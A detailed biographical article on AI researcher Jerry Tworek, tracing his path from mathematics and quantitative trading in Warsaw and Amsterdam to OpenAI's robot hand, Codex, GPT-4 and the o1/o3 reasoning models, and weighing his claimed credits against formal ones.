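# Jerry Tworek: from mathematics in Warsaw to reasoning models at OpenAI and Core Automation

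## Mathematics in Warsaw and work in finance, before 2019

Jerry Tworek is a Polish artificial intelligence researcher who studied mathematics and worked in quantitative finance before joining OpenAI in 2019. He stayed for nearly seven years and belonged to the core group behind the o1 and o3 models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He left in January 2026 and founded an AI laboratory, Core Automation, the same year. *Jerry Tworek & Core Automation*, a summer 2026 newsletter from the event host AGI House, lists him as its chief executive. Axios (2026) described the company as a developer of continual learning models, which keep learning from new experience after release without losing what they learned before.

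His career is hard to follow without a few technical terms. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, trained to predict text. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the words so far. It can answer questions, write code or carry out tasks by repeating that step. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. For each position in a text, a transformer computes how much weight to give every earlier position, so a word from many pages back can influence the next prediction.

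Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward, making behaviour that scores well more likely. The program observes its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a reward that may be positive, negative or zero. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and training adjusts it to raise the total reward over time. Nobody supplies the correct action at each step, and a good action may bring a reward only much later. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's lecture *Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the simpler case of a program that learns once from a fixed dataset and never interacts with an outside world. Tworek explained the idea through dog training in an October 2025 interview, The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks*.

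He is best known for reasoning models, which combine the two kinds of training. They are language models that have learned through reinforcement learning to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

### Education

The Org's *Jerry Tworek*, a career profile on a website of company organisation charts, lists a bachelor's (2008–2012) and a master's (2012–2013) in applied mathematics from the University of Warsaw. Polish students usually take three years for a bachelor's and two for a master's, so the split is slightly odd, though the total of five years is ordinary.

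One chapter of the MAD Podcast interview is titled "Before OpenAI: Growing up in Poland, Dropping out of School, Trading", which seems to conflict with Tworek having finished a master's degree. Kowalski's written retelling of the interview, *GPT-5 ≈ o3.1! OpenAI Details Thinking Mechanism*, may explain the title. It says that Tworek enrolled at Warsaw at 18 to become a mathematician, but grew tired of the rigidity of academia and gave up the ambition. It doesn't mention an unfinished degree. If this account is right, Tworek gave up an academic career rather than a degree, and the chapter title is loosely worded.

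This is probably the better reading, but Kowalski's piece is a rough paraphrase (it misspells the host's name) and cannot settle the matter. The opposite error is also possible, because profiles like The Org's are typically built from a list of schools and years, which looks much the same whether or not the student graduated. TrendForce's *OpenAI Loses Key Reasoning Leader Jerry Tworek* (2026), relaying the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, also credits him with a Warsaw master's in mathematics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because QbitAI may well have relied on Tworek's own description of himself. No university record has surfaced to confirm either degree, so the conflict over "dropping out" remains.

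### Google, JP Morgan and the first jobs

The Org lists an undated software engineering internship at Google first. Tworek worked there on a system for gathering and analysing data on latency, the time a computer system takes to respond. He then did research for Google's social products on collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the choices of people with similar tastes.

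In 2012, while still a student according to the profile's dates, he was an intern in equity derivatives structuring at the bank JP Morgan Chase. An equity derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of shares, and structurers design such contracts for clients. Tworek developed a platform for calculating and reporting "algorithmic tradable indices". Such an index tracks a portfolio that follows a fixed rule, such as holding the ten steadiest shares in a market and updating the selection each month. Banks sell products whose payouts depend on these indices, so their values must be calculated correctly and on time.

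The profile lists two jobs for 2013, quantitative analyst at Decura and realtime graphics engineer at Platige Image, a Warsaw animation and visual effects studio. It gives only the year, so it is unclear whether he held them at the same time or one after the other. Kowalski and TrendForce both leave out the graphics job, which makes his path from mathematics to trading look more direct than it was.

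### Five years in Amsterdam

Tworek's last employer before OpenAI was Independent View, where The Org lists him as a senior quantitative researcher responsible for new investment strategies and risk management. The Org again gives no dates. TrendForce, citing QbitAI, reported that he spent five years in Amsterdam as a quantitative researcher developing strategies for trading futures, but did not name the firm. Futures are agreements to buy or sell something, such as oil or a basket of shares, at a set price on a later date.

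The place and type of work match published descriptions of Independent View. Pai (2020), in *Dutch multi-strategy CTA returns capital to investors and ceases operations*, described it as an Amsterdam firm, founded in 2012, that offered twelve systematic trading strategies. (A CTA, or commodity trading adviser, manages clients' money mainly through futures.) In its recruitment listing, the firm described short to medium-term quantitative strategies on global futures markets.

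QbitAI is the only source for the claim that he spent five years in Amsterdam. The figure is plausible, since his last dated job before Independent View is from 2013 and he joined OpenAI in 2019, which leaves enough time for a five-year stay but not a much longer one.

According to Kowalski, Tworek left JP Morgan "to co-found a hedge fund", which fits badly with the other accounts. Independent View was founded in 2012, when The Org places Tworek at JP Morgan and at university. The profile lists him as a senior researcher at Independent View and doesn't mention him founding anything. He could have co-founded another fund, but no other account of his career mentions one. Kowalski's wording seems more likely to be a garbled paraphrase.

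Tworek's shortest account of these years is in a copy of his homepage, *Jerry Tworek's Homepage*, where he calls himself "Mathematician at heart" and a "Former quant trader, sometimes still passionate about financial markets". The list of work below this description begins with his first project at OpenAI and includes nothing from finance.

This kind of self-description is decent evidence for the outline of a career, since former colleagues can see it and object, but it is much weaker evidence for exact dates or for how much of a project one person did. No employer record found so far confirms the Google and JP Morgan internships, the two jobs in 2013 or the position at Independent View, which closed in April 2020.

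### What a quantitative researcher does

A quantitative researcher looks for patterns in market data that help predict prices, and turns them into rules that a computer can trade on. Pinely's *Junior Quantitative Researcher* (2026), a job advertisement from another Amsterdam trading firm, describes the task as analysing global markets and creating and optimising profitable strategies. The patterns are weak, and most of the work is telling them apart from chance.

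Suppose that the price of a futures contract drifts upward by an average of 0.05% a day, while its random daily movements have a standard deviation of 1%. Over a year of about 250 trading days, the drift adds up to more than 12%, a return any fund would welcome. On a single day, though, the standard deviation is twenty times the drift. Averaging over *n* days reduces the random error to 1%/√*n*. A common rule of thumb is to trust a result only when it is at least twice its random error. Here that requires 2 × 1%/√*n* = 0.05%, which gives *n* = 1,600 trading days, or more than six years, and by then the drift may have disappeared.

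One remedy is to look for the same pattern in many markets at once. If 25 unrelated contracts all drifted in the same way, they would provide 1,600 daily observations in 64 days. Real markets tend to move together, so the gain is smaller. Trend-following, one type of strategy that Independent View offered, applies this kind of averaging continuously. The program averages recent returns in each market, buys where the average is clearly positive and sells where it is clearly negative.

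Researchers can also fool themselves by testing many rules. If they test 100 worthless ones against the same threshold, they should expect four or five to pass by luck, so careful firms set aside data the researchers have not used and test the passing rules on it.

In an episode of Signals and Threads, a podcast from the trading firm Jane Street, the researcher and trader In Young Cho discusses the same difficulties of little data, a lot of noise, and markets whose behaviour changes frequently. The episode also covers how much trading, research and software engineering overlap, often in one person's work. This overlap probably explains why Tworek calls himself a former trader while his career profile lists him as a researcher.

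### From trading to reinforcement learning

TrendForce reported that the Amsterdam work, which involved optimisation and signal extraction, eventually steered Tworek towards reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning terms, a trading strategy is a policy that turns observations (prices and the contracts already held) into actions (buy, sell or wait), and the reward is profit after costs. Since every trade costs money and changes what the fund holds, today's best action depends on the trades the program will make later. A price forecast alone does not determine the best sequence of trades, which is the kind of problem reinforcement learning deals with.

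Kowalski tells it more as a break with finance. In his retelling, Tworek had grown weary of trading and felt stuck in his career when he came across DQN, the "deep Q-network" from the AI company DeepMind. DQN learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen and the score. Its neural network estimates a quantity *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect from taking action *a* in situation *s* and playing as well as possible afterwards. After each move, training pulls the estimate towards

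*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward that just arrived, *s*′ is the new situation, the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available there, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. To play, the program mostly picks the action with the highest *Q*. Tworek had thought, by Kowalski's account, that classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) lacked true intelligence. DQN impressed him because it learned complex behaviour.

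The two stories are compatible, since Tworek could have been bored with the job and still taken an idea from it. But both are second-hand at best. Code that he published before joining OpenAI is firmer evidence.

Tworek created his library *vel* on 9 May 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The library is hosted under the account MillionIntegrals, which his homepage links to, and its suggested citation names him. He called it a hobby project, and its name is short for "velocity". According to the documentation, each new experiment had meant copying code from older ones, then "gluing, tweaking and debugging" until the pieces worked together. He wanted well-tested components that matched the accuracy of published results and that a researcher could combine by writing a short configuration file.

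In an early version of the documentation, preserved in a copy on GitHub, Tworek wrote that he was concentrating on computer vision and reinforcement learning. It lists version 0.4.1 of PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks, as a requirement. That version came out in July 2018 and version 1.0 followed in December, so the text most likely describes the library in the second half of 2018. By then the library included DQN "as described by DeepMind in their Nature publication", three later improvements to it, and five policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from estimates of *Q*.

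His worked example trains a program to play Breakout, an Atari game, with an algorithm called advantage actor-critic. One part of the network, the actor, gives each possible move a probability, and another part, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow. Sixteen copies of the game run in parallel. After five moves in each, the program compares the rewards with the critic's predictions, makes the moves that did better than predicted more likely and the others less likely, and corrects the critic. The script repeats this about 137,500 times, for 11 million moves. Tworek set the discount *γ* to 0.99, so a point that arrives 100 moves later counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

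The library has a known date and therefore supports one part of Kowalski's story, the interest in DQN. It also shows that Tworek was implementing the main published algorithms in his own time before OpenAI hired him. It doesn't show whether he ever used reinforcement learning to trade.

The early documentation includes no language models. A later version, which requires PyTorch 1.0 and may therefore date from after Tworek's move to OpenAI, has small ones that predict text one character at a time, with an example that learns from the works of Shakespeare. They use recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. Transformers appear only in a list of features he thought he might add next, for machine translation.

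## Robotics, Codex and GPT-4: what the papers and credits show

Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, probably in the first half of the year, since he had been there for nearly seven years when he left in January 2026. The Org lists him from 2019 as a research scientist in neural program synthesis (using neural networks to write computer programs). But his first published work at the company was on a robot hand, so he probably took that title later.

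Accounts of Tworek's arrival often say OpenAI had about thirty employees, which is hard to believe because the robotics team alone had 18 members by October 2019. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) lists them all. A staff of thirty would have left twelve people for everything else, including the language models and the game-playing programs. The figure may come from an earlier year or cover only part of the company, but no headcount published at the time has been found to confirm either explanation.

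### The robot hand

The robotics team wanted a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Existing software could work out which faces to turn, so the hard part was sensing the cube and controlling the fingers. The hand had to learn two moves: turning the top face by 90 degrees and flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. Collecting enough training data on a physical robot would have been slow and expensive, so the team trained the control program entirely in simulation.

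The simulated cube had 26 small blocks that could move in 66 independent ways, so its faces could be partly turned as well as aligned. It jammed too easily when the blocks were perfectly square, so the team bevelled their edges by 1.425 mm. The team trained the control program by reinforcement learning, with a reward for bringing the cube closer to the next goal, a bonus of 5 for reaching the goal, and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube. The program accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months.

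A program that has practised in only one simulation tends to fail on a real robot, because no simulation matches reality exactly. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the friction, weights and sizes in the simulation so that the program has to cope with all of them. Researchers had previously chosen the ranges by hand. The team's new method, automatic domain randomisation, widened them as the program improved:

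1. Each physical quantity starts at a single value, so its lower and upper limits are the same.
2. The algorithm sets one quantity to one of its limits, draws the others at random from their current ranges, and measures how well the program performs.
3. After enough measurements at that limit it takes the average. If the average is above a high threshold, the limit moves outward by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, the limit moves back.

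By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² (in reality it is about 9.8) and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. The control program had a memory, and the team hypothesised that it could not memorise a solution for so many different worlds and would instead learn to work out, within a few seconds, which kind of world it was in. The tests support this. In simulation, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, and when the researchers wiped the program's memory mid-trial, it slowed down and then recovered.

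On the real robot, a separate neural network estimated the cube's position from three cameras, a motion capture system tracked the fingertips, and sensors inside a modified cube reported the angles of its faces. The team gave each version of the program ten trials on one fixed scramble, which required 43 moves (26 face turns and 17 flips). The best version averaged 26.8 moves, getting at least halfway in six trials and finishing in two. When the face angles also came from the cameras, it got halfway twice and never finished. A version trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 1.8 moves.

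Two of the ten trials with a full scramble succeeded, a rate of 20%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The scramble was also close to the hardest possible, and most scrambles would need fewer turns.

On his homepage, Tworek writes that he delivered one of the "core breakthroughs" behind this result, without saying which. The detailed contribution notes at the end of the paper don't call anything a breakthrough, but they credit Tworek alone with the simulation model of the cube. They also credit him, Mateusz Litwin and Lei Zhang with improving automatic domain randomisation for reinforcement learning, after three other colleagues developed the first version.

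The work on randomisation fits his claim better. He links the breakthrough to the transfer from simulation to reality, and Akkaya and colleagues name automatic domain randomisation as one of the project's two key components, along with the robot platform. They made little effort to match the simulated cube to a real one and used the simulated cube as a plausible starting point for the randomisation. If his claim refers to this work, he shared the breakthrough with at least two other people. He is not among the six people credited in the notes with leading parts of the project and setting its direction.

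### Codex and the HumanEval test

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could write simple programs from a description without being trained specifically to do so. Tworek says he started the company's research into training large language models on code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper from that research and introduced the models, called Codex.

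In May 2020 the team collected Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. After removing files that looked machine-generated or had very long lines, they had 159 GB of code. They continued training GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable values in the network) on 100 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Python programs contain a lot of indentation, so the team added special tokens for runs of spaces, which reduced the number of tokens needed to represent the code by about 30%. Starting from a model already trained on English made training faster but, to the team's surprise, did not improve the final result, perhaps because there was so much code to learn from.

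Earlier researchers had mostly graded generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution. Resemblance is a poor measure because two programs can look different and do the same thing, or differ by one character that breaks one of them. Chen and colleagues ran the code instead. They wrote 164 problems by hand, because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones, and called the collection HumanEval. Each problem gives the model the first line of a Python function and a plain-language description of what it should do, and the model has to write the rest. The code counts as correct only if it passes all of that problem's tests, of which there are 7.7 on average. One problem is to sum the odd numbers in even positions of a list, which the largest Codex model had a 17% chance of solving in a single attempt.

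The team's measure, pass@*k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. Making only *k* attempts would give a noisy estimate. They therefore made *n* = 200 attempts at each problem, counted the number *c* that were correct, and calculated

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

averaged over all the problems. Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice of *k* attempts contains only failures.

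Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and gets 2 right. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three of the attempts, and C(8, 3) = 56 of those contain only failures. So pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@3 from the 20% success rate, as 1 − 0.8³ or about 49%, is biased.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 6.4% | 11.3% | 21.4% |
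| GPT-J, 6 billion | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

OpenAI's GPT models scored close to zero without the extra training. The publicly available models GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained on text that included some code. A Codex model with a twentieth of GPT-J's parameters slightly outperformed GPT-J.

The largest Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in one attempt and 46.8% within ten. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved about 97% within ten, so its successes were concentrated in the easier problems. Pass@100 counts a problem as solved if any of a hundred attempts passes the tests, but a programmer who wants a suggestion usually has no tests to pick out a correct answer. Codex-S, a version with further training on correct, self-contained functions, solved 37.7% of the problems in one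 attempt and 77.5% within a hundred. When the team chose one of the hundred attempts without tests, by taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, Codex-S solved 44.5%.

Codex was also weak at following long instructions. Each additional step in a description cut its success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can program two steps in a row can usually program ten. On the hardest level of APPS, a collection of programming contest problems, the largest model solved 0.02% of the problems on the first attempt. When the code it was continuing contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt asked for correct code, and this gap grew with the size of the model. Chen and colleagues treated this as a failure of alignment because the model could have been more helpful.

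### GitHub Copilot and the first Codex release

GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types, appeared in June 2021. In August, OpenAI gave outside developers access to Codex models. Copilot ran on a separate production version descended from the models in the paper, so the HumanEval scores are not an exact measure of Copilot's performance. The paper's author list also does not show who trained the production model.

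Tworek writes that he conducted "all stages of research" for the Copilot model and trained it. This wording suggests that he did it alone, though he may mean only that he took part in every stage. In other entries, he calls himself "the primary contributor" to the Codex models and "one of the primary contributors" to the paper. The paper's credits support the more modest wording. He is second of its 58 authors, one of six marked as equal contributors, and one of four listed as contacts.

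The scores improved quickly. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a later Codex model, code-davinci-002, at 47.0% for a single attempt on HumanEval. Coding models have since gone from completing single functions to carrying out whole software projects. By May 2025, OpenAI had reused the name Codex for an agent that could propose changes to a code repository on its own.

### Mathematics, code search and filling gaps

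Codex did much better when tests could pick out the right answer from many attempts. Mathematical word problems don't come with such tests, so Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a second model, a verifier, to choose among the attempts (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). They first commissioned GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school-level problems that take two to eight steps to solve. A language model trained briefly on the worked solutions then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. The team marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and the verifier learned to predict the mark. Given a new problem, the system wrote 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier rated highest.

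A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. Generating more solutions per problem improved the results up to about 400 solutions, then made them worse, probably because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. Without a verifier, the smaller model solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it had to answer immediately. These written steps are a chain of thought, like those of Tworek's later reasoning models.

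Tworek says that some ideas from teaching models to program carried over to this project. He doesn't name them, but the most likely one is choosing among many attempts.

*Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to search for code using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and related pieces get similar lists. The team trained a model on functions from open-source projects and their descriptions, moving each function's embedding closer to that of its own description and away from the others in the same batch. A search then returns the functions whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The method beat the previous best result on a standard code search test by a relative 20.8%. The code models started out as Codex models, so they built on Tworek's earlier work.

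A language model predicts text only from what comes before it, so a programmer cannot easily use it to insert something into an existing file. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) solved this in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* by rearranging the training data. They cut half of the documents at random into a beginning, a middle and an end, and moved the middle to the back, with markers to show the new order. The model still predicts the next piece of text, but it can now use the text on both sides to predict the middle. The team trained eight sizes of model with and without this change, once on code and once on ordinary language, and found no loss in normal writing. Teaching the skill to a model that had already been trained took much more computation.

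In March 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services, and a code interpreter, which let it run programs it had written. Tworek's homepage has one entry for these two products and another for ChatGPT.

### His credit on GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists its contributors by task. Tworek appears as "Code lead" among the core contributors to reinforcement learning and alignment. He is also one of 17 people listed under code capability, one of 15 under optimisation and architecture in the pretraining section, and a member of the group that evaluated the model's coding.

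Tworek goes further on his homepage, saying that his team's research made GPT-4 the best model in the world at solving programming challenges. The HumanEval results support this. GPT-4 solved 67.0% of the problems, against 48.1% for its predecessor GPT-3.5 and 65.8% for a system that combined GPT-3.5 with automatically generated tests. It still performed poorly compared with human competitors. Its rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, was below the fifth percentile, and it solved 3 of 45 hard problems from LeetCode, a site for practising interview questions.

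Outsiders cannot tell how much of GPT-4's 67% score on HumanEval came from the research of Tworek's team. OpenAI ran the test on the base model, after pretraining but before the reinforcement learning stage in which Tworek was code lead. His team's work may well have shaped the pretraining too, but OpenAI withheld nearly all details of the data and training method.

Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted its pass rate on most HumanEval problems from the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The prediction relied on the average of −log(pass rate) shrinking as a power of the computation spent on training. It was accurate for most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest ones.

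### Claimed and formal credit

| Work | Role according to Tworek's homepage | Formal credit |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hand, 2019 | Delivered one of the core breakthroughs | Built the cube model; one of three who improved the randomisation |
| GitHub Copilot, 2021 | Conducted all stages of research and trained the model | None found |
| Codex paper, 2021 | Started the research; one of the primary contributors | Second of 58 authors; one of six equal contributors |
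| Verifiers, 2021 | Some ideas carried over from programming | Eighth of 12 authors |
| Code embeddings, 2022 | Some of his work helped the team | Sixth of 25 authors |
| Filling in the middle, 2022 | Supervised and advised the research | Sixth of seven authors |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | His team's research made it useful to programmers | None found |
| GPT-4, 2023 | His team's research made it the best at programming challenges | Code lead; on three further lists |
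| Plugins and code interpreter, 2023 | Led the research | None found |

The formal credits don't contradict the homepage, but some can confirm more than others. Author order is the weakest evidence. The robotics paper lists its authors alphabetically, so Tworek's thirteenth place there doesn't show how much he contributed. In the verifier paper, the six names after the two lead authors are also alphabetical, from Bavarian to Tworek, so his eighth place probably reflects his surname more than his share of the work. He is sixth on both the embedding paper and the fill-in-the-middle paper, but he says he gave some help on one and supervised the other. In many sciences supervisors are listed near the end, which would fit his account of supervising, but the order alone doesn't establish that he did.

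A mark of equal contribution is more informative because it separates a small group from the rest. In the Codex paper, it is about as strong evidence of Tworek's central role as an author list can give. It doesn't show which of the six had the original idea, so the only evidence that Tworek started the research is his own statement.

Contribution notes go further by connecting a person to a task, but they rarely show how much the task mattered or how much of it each person did, and the team writes them about its own work. A title such as "Code lead" shows that someone was responsible for an area, not that they did the work in it.

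The only evidence of Tworek's role in Copilot, ChatGPT and the plugins is his own account and some general support from the press. The Decoder called him a key player in building ChatGPT, GPT-4 and OpenAI's first coding models. That article appeared when he left OpenAI in 2026, years after the events, and gives no details against which to check his more specific claims.

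## Leading the work on reasoning models, and the titles he held

Tworek's homepage lists nothing between the ChatGPT plugins of March 2023 and o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. He says he led the team that researched how to use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. OpenAI's credits support this claim better than any he makes about Copilot or ChatGPT.

### How a model learns to reason

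The training starts with a pretrained language model and a set of problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many chains of thought for each problem. The program rewards those that end in the right answer, and an update to the network makes the rewarded text more likely and the unrewarded text less likely. The cycle then repeats with other problems.

OpenAI has not published the algorithm behind o1, but other laboratories have described theirs. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At each training step, their model wrote 16 solutions to each of 64 programming problems. A solution received a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares each reward with the average for the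 same problem.

Suppose the problem is 17 × 24. A quarter of the time the model splits it into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and adds these to get 408. The rest of the time it guesses. In eight attempts it splits twice and is right both times, and it guesses six times and is right once. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, so each correct attempt is 0.625 above the average and each wrong one 0.375 below it. (GRPO also divides these differences by their standard deviation, a step left out here.)

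Let *p* be the probability of splitting, and suppose a single adjustable value *θ* controls it through *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*)). At *p* = 0.25, *θ* is about −1.10. The basic policy gradient rule multiplies each attempt's difference from the average by 1 − *p* if the model split and by −*p* if it guessed, then averages the results:

[2 × 0.625 × 0.75 − 1 × 0.625 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.375 × 0.25] / 8 ≈ 0.156.

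With a step size of 1, *θ* rises to about −0.94 and *p* rises from 25% to 28%. Nobody had to label splitting as the better method. A real model has billions of adjustable values and far more than two ways to begin, but the update follows the same principle.

The middle term in the sum is the lucky guess, which earned as much as a sound calculation. Here the five failed guesses outweigh it, but if bad reasoning usually led to the right answer, this kind of training would make such reasoning more common.

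The method also stalls when the attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail, because every reward then equals the average. Ficek and colleagues suggest this as one reason why reinforcement learning gained them so little. Imitating worked solutions from another reasoning model raised their smaller model's score on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, from 21.7% to 46.7%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to only 48.5%. OpenAI had no earlier large reasoning model to imitate when it built o1, the first of them.

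### From Q* to o1

Tworek worked on the reasoning approach known as Q\* and Strawberry before it became o1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. In textbooks, *Q*\* is the symbol for the *Q* function of a perfect player, which DQN tries to estimate. The name may allude to this, but it is poor evidence of how the method worked.

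Some of the groundwork came from a team called MathGen, which tried to improve the models' mathematical reasoning. Hunter Lightman, later one of the main contributors to o1, describes the team's early work in TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*. Noam Brown, another main contributor, told the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital that o1 came out of years of research, much of which had failed. He said OpenAI's leaders believed that something in this direction had to work and kept funding the research.

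OpenAI's list of contributors to o1 credits seven people, in alphabetical order, with leading reasoning research: Jakub Pachocki, Jerry Tworek, Liam Fedus, Lukasz Kaiser, Mark Chen, Szymon Sidor and Wojciech Zaremba. Only Tworek's name has the note "(overall)". This is the clearest formal credit of his career, and it places him in charge of the research as a whole.

Tworek is not among the 21 people credited separately as "foundational contributors" to o1, but that group includes his earlier collaborators Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju, lead authors on the 2021 paper about verifiers, and Ilge Akkaya, from the robot hand project. Pachocki and Chen are also listed among the eight executive leaders, but Tworek is not. Chinese press reports relayed by TrendForce call him the "Father of Reasoning Models", which is hard to reconcile with the number of people credited.

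### What o1 could do

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared o1 and an early version, o1-preview, with GPT-4o, which had not learned to reason this way.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, one answer per question | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
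| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

The AIME is a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high school students. OpenAI chose it partly because the best models now did too well on older collections, including GSM8K, which Tworek's colleagues had built only three years earlier. When a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 answers to each problem, o1 reached 93%. This is much the same idea as the 2021 verifier. (The announcement's text puts GPT-4o at 12% on the AIME, which matches neither figure in its own table.)

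GPQA Diamond is a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. OpenAI recruited people with doctorates to answer them, and o1 did better, which is where the press got the phrase "PhD-level". Its scores ranged from 64.7% in chemistry to 92.8% in physics. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects. Separately, human raters strongly preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not in some writing tasks.

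More important for later work, o1's accuracy on the AIME rose steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the time the model spent on each answer. OpenAI plotted both against computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation. Still, OpenAI now had another way to improve models besides a bigger pretraining run.

### The programming contests

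In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which lists Tworek under leadership, OpenAI used three systems to test whether a model needs a contest strategy designed by people. The first was o1. The second, o1-ioi, had further reinforcement learning on programming problems and used an elaborate procedure for choosing which programs to submit. The third, o1's successor o3, worked largely without such a procedure.

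IOI problems consist of subtasks that earn points separately, and a contestant may submit 50 programs per problem. The procedure for o1-ioi worked as follows:

1. For each subtask, the model wrote 10,000 candidate programs.
2. It also wrote programs to generate random test inputs, and validators to check that the inputs obeyed the subtask's rules. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, until it had 256.
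3. Candidates that gave identical outputs on all 256 inputs went into one cluster.
4. Each candidate received a score based on a learned estimate of its quality and on its failures in the public tests and the model's own. A cluster's score was the average of its members', less a penalty for each program already submitted from it.
5. The system submitted the best program from the best cluster, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest. After solving an easier subtask, it threw out candidates for harder ones that disagreed with the solution.

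The system entered the 2024 IOI under the same rules as the contestants, with ten hours for six problems. It scored 213 points out of 600, in the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have averaged 156 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The model was already generating programs good enough for a gold medal, but the system could not reliably select them. Codex had shown a similar gap in 2021 between its success rates with one attempt and with a hundred.

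OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems. The model wrote 1,024 programs for each from the plain problem statement, and the team submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. o3 scored 395.64. During training, it had learned on its own to check a program by writing a second one, slow but simple enough to trust, and comparing their outputs on small inputs.

Extra training on programming raised o1's rating on the contest site Codeforces from 1,673 to 1,807. Rejecting any program that failed the public tests raised it to 2,092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2,214. An early version of o3 reached 2,724, in the 99.8th percentile, without that procedure.

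OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning had made hand-designed strategies unnecessary, but its results show only that o3 could win gold without one. o3 had more training than o1-ioi and also used a different strategy, and OpenAI did not report how o3 would have done with the older procedure added. Researchers also still use hand-designed methods. Ficek and colleagues group similar programs, submit ten at a time and feed the scores back to the model. On the 2025 problems, this raised their larger model's score from 343.9 points after the first round to 502.0 after the fifth. A version built for the 2026 IOI scored 535.4, above the top human contestant's 498.27.

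### o3, the agents and GPT-5

Contest problems are short and come with exact tests, unlike most programming work. The 2025 paper therefore included SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects, on which o3 outscored o1 by 22.8 percentage points. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and built several products on it over the next four months.

Tworek's homepage describes the Codex agent of May 2025 as trained on top of o3. It ran on cloud computers, so it could work on many tasks at once. ChatGPT agent followed in July, using the same technology to operate a computer and a web browser. The homepage calls GPT-5, released in August, "heavily based on o3". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a fast model, another for deeper reasoning, and a router that chooses between them for each request.

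In his homepage entry for o1, Tworek writes that he led the team. He writes "we" in the entries for o3 and the Codex agent, and mentions no people in those for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. According to Chinese reports relayed by TrendForce, however, he led the deployment of GPT-5 and the development of ChatGPT's agents. The reporters may have assumed that he led all the work listed on his homepage.

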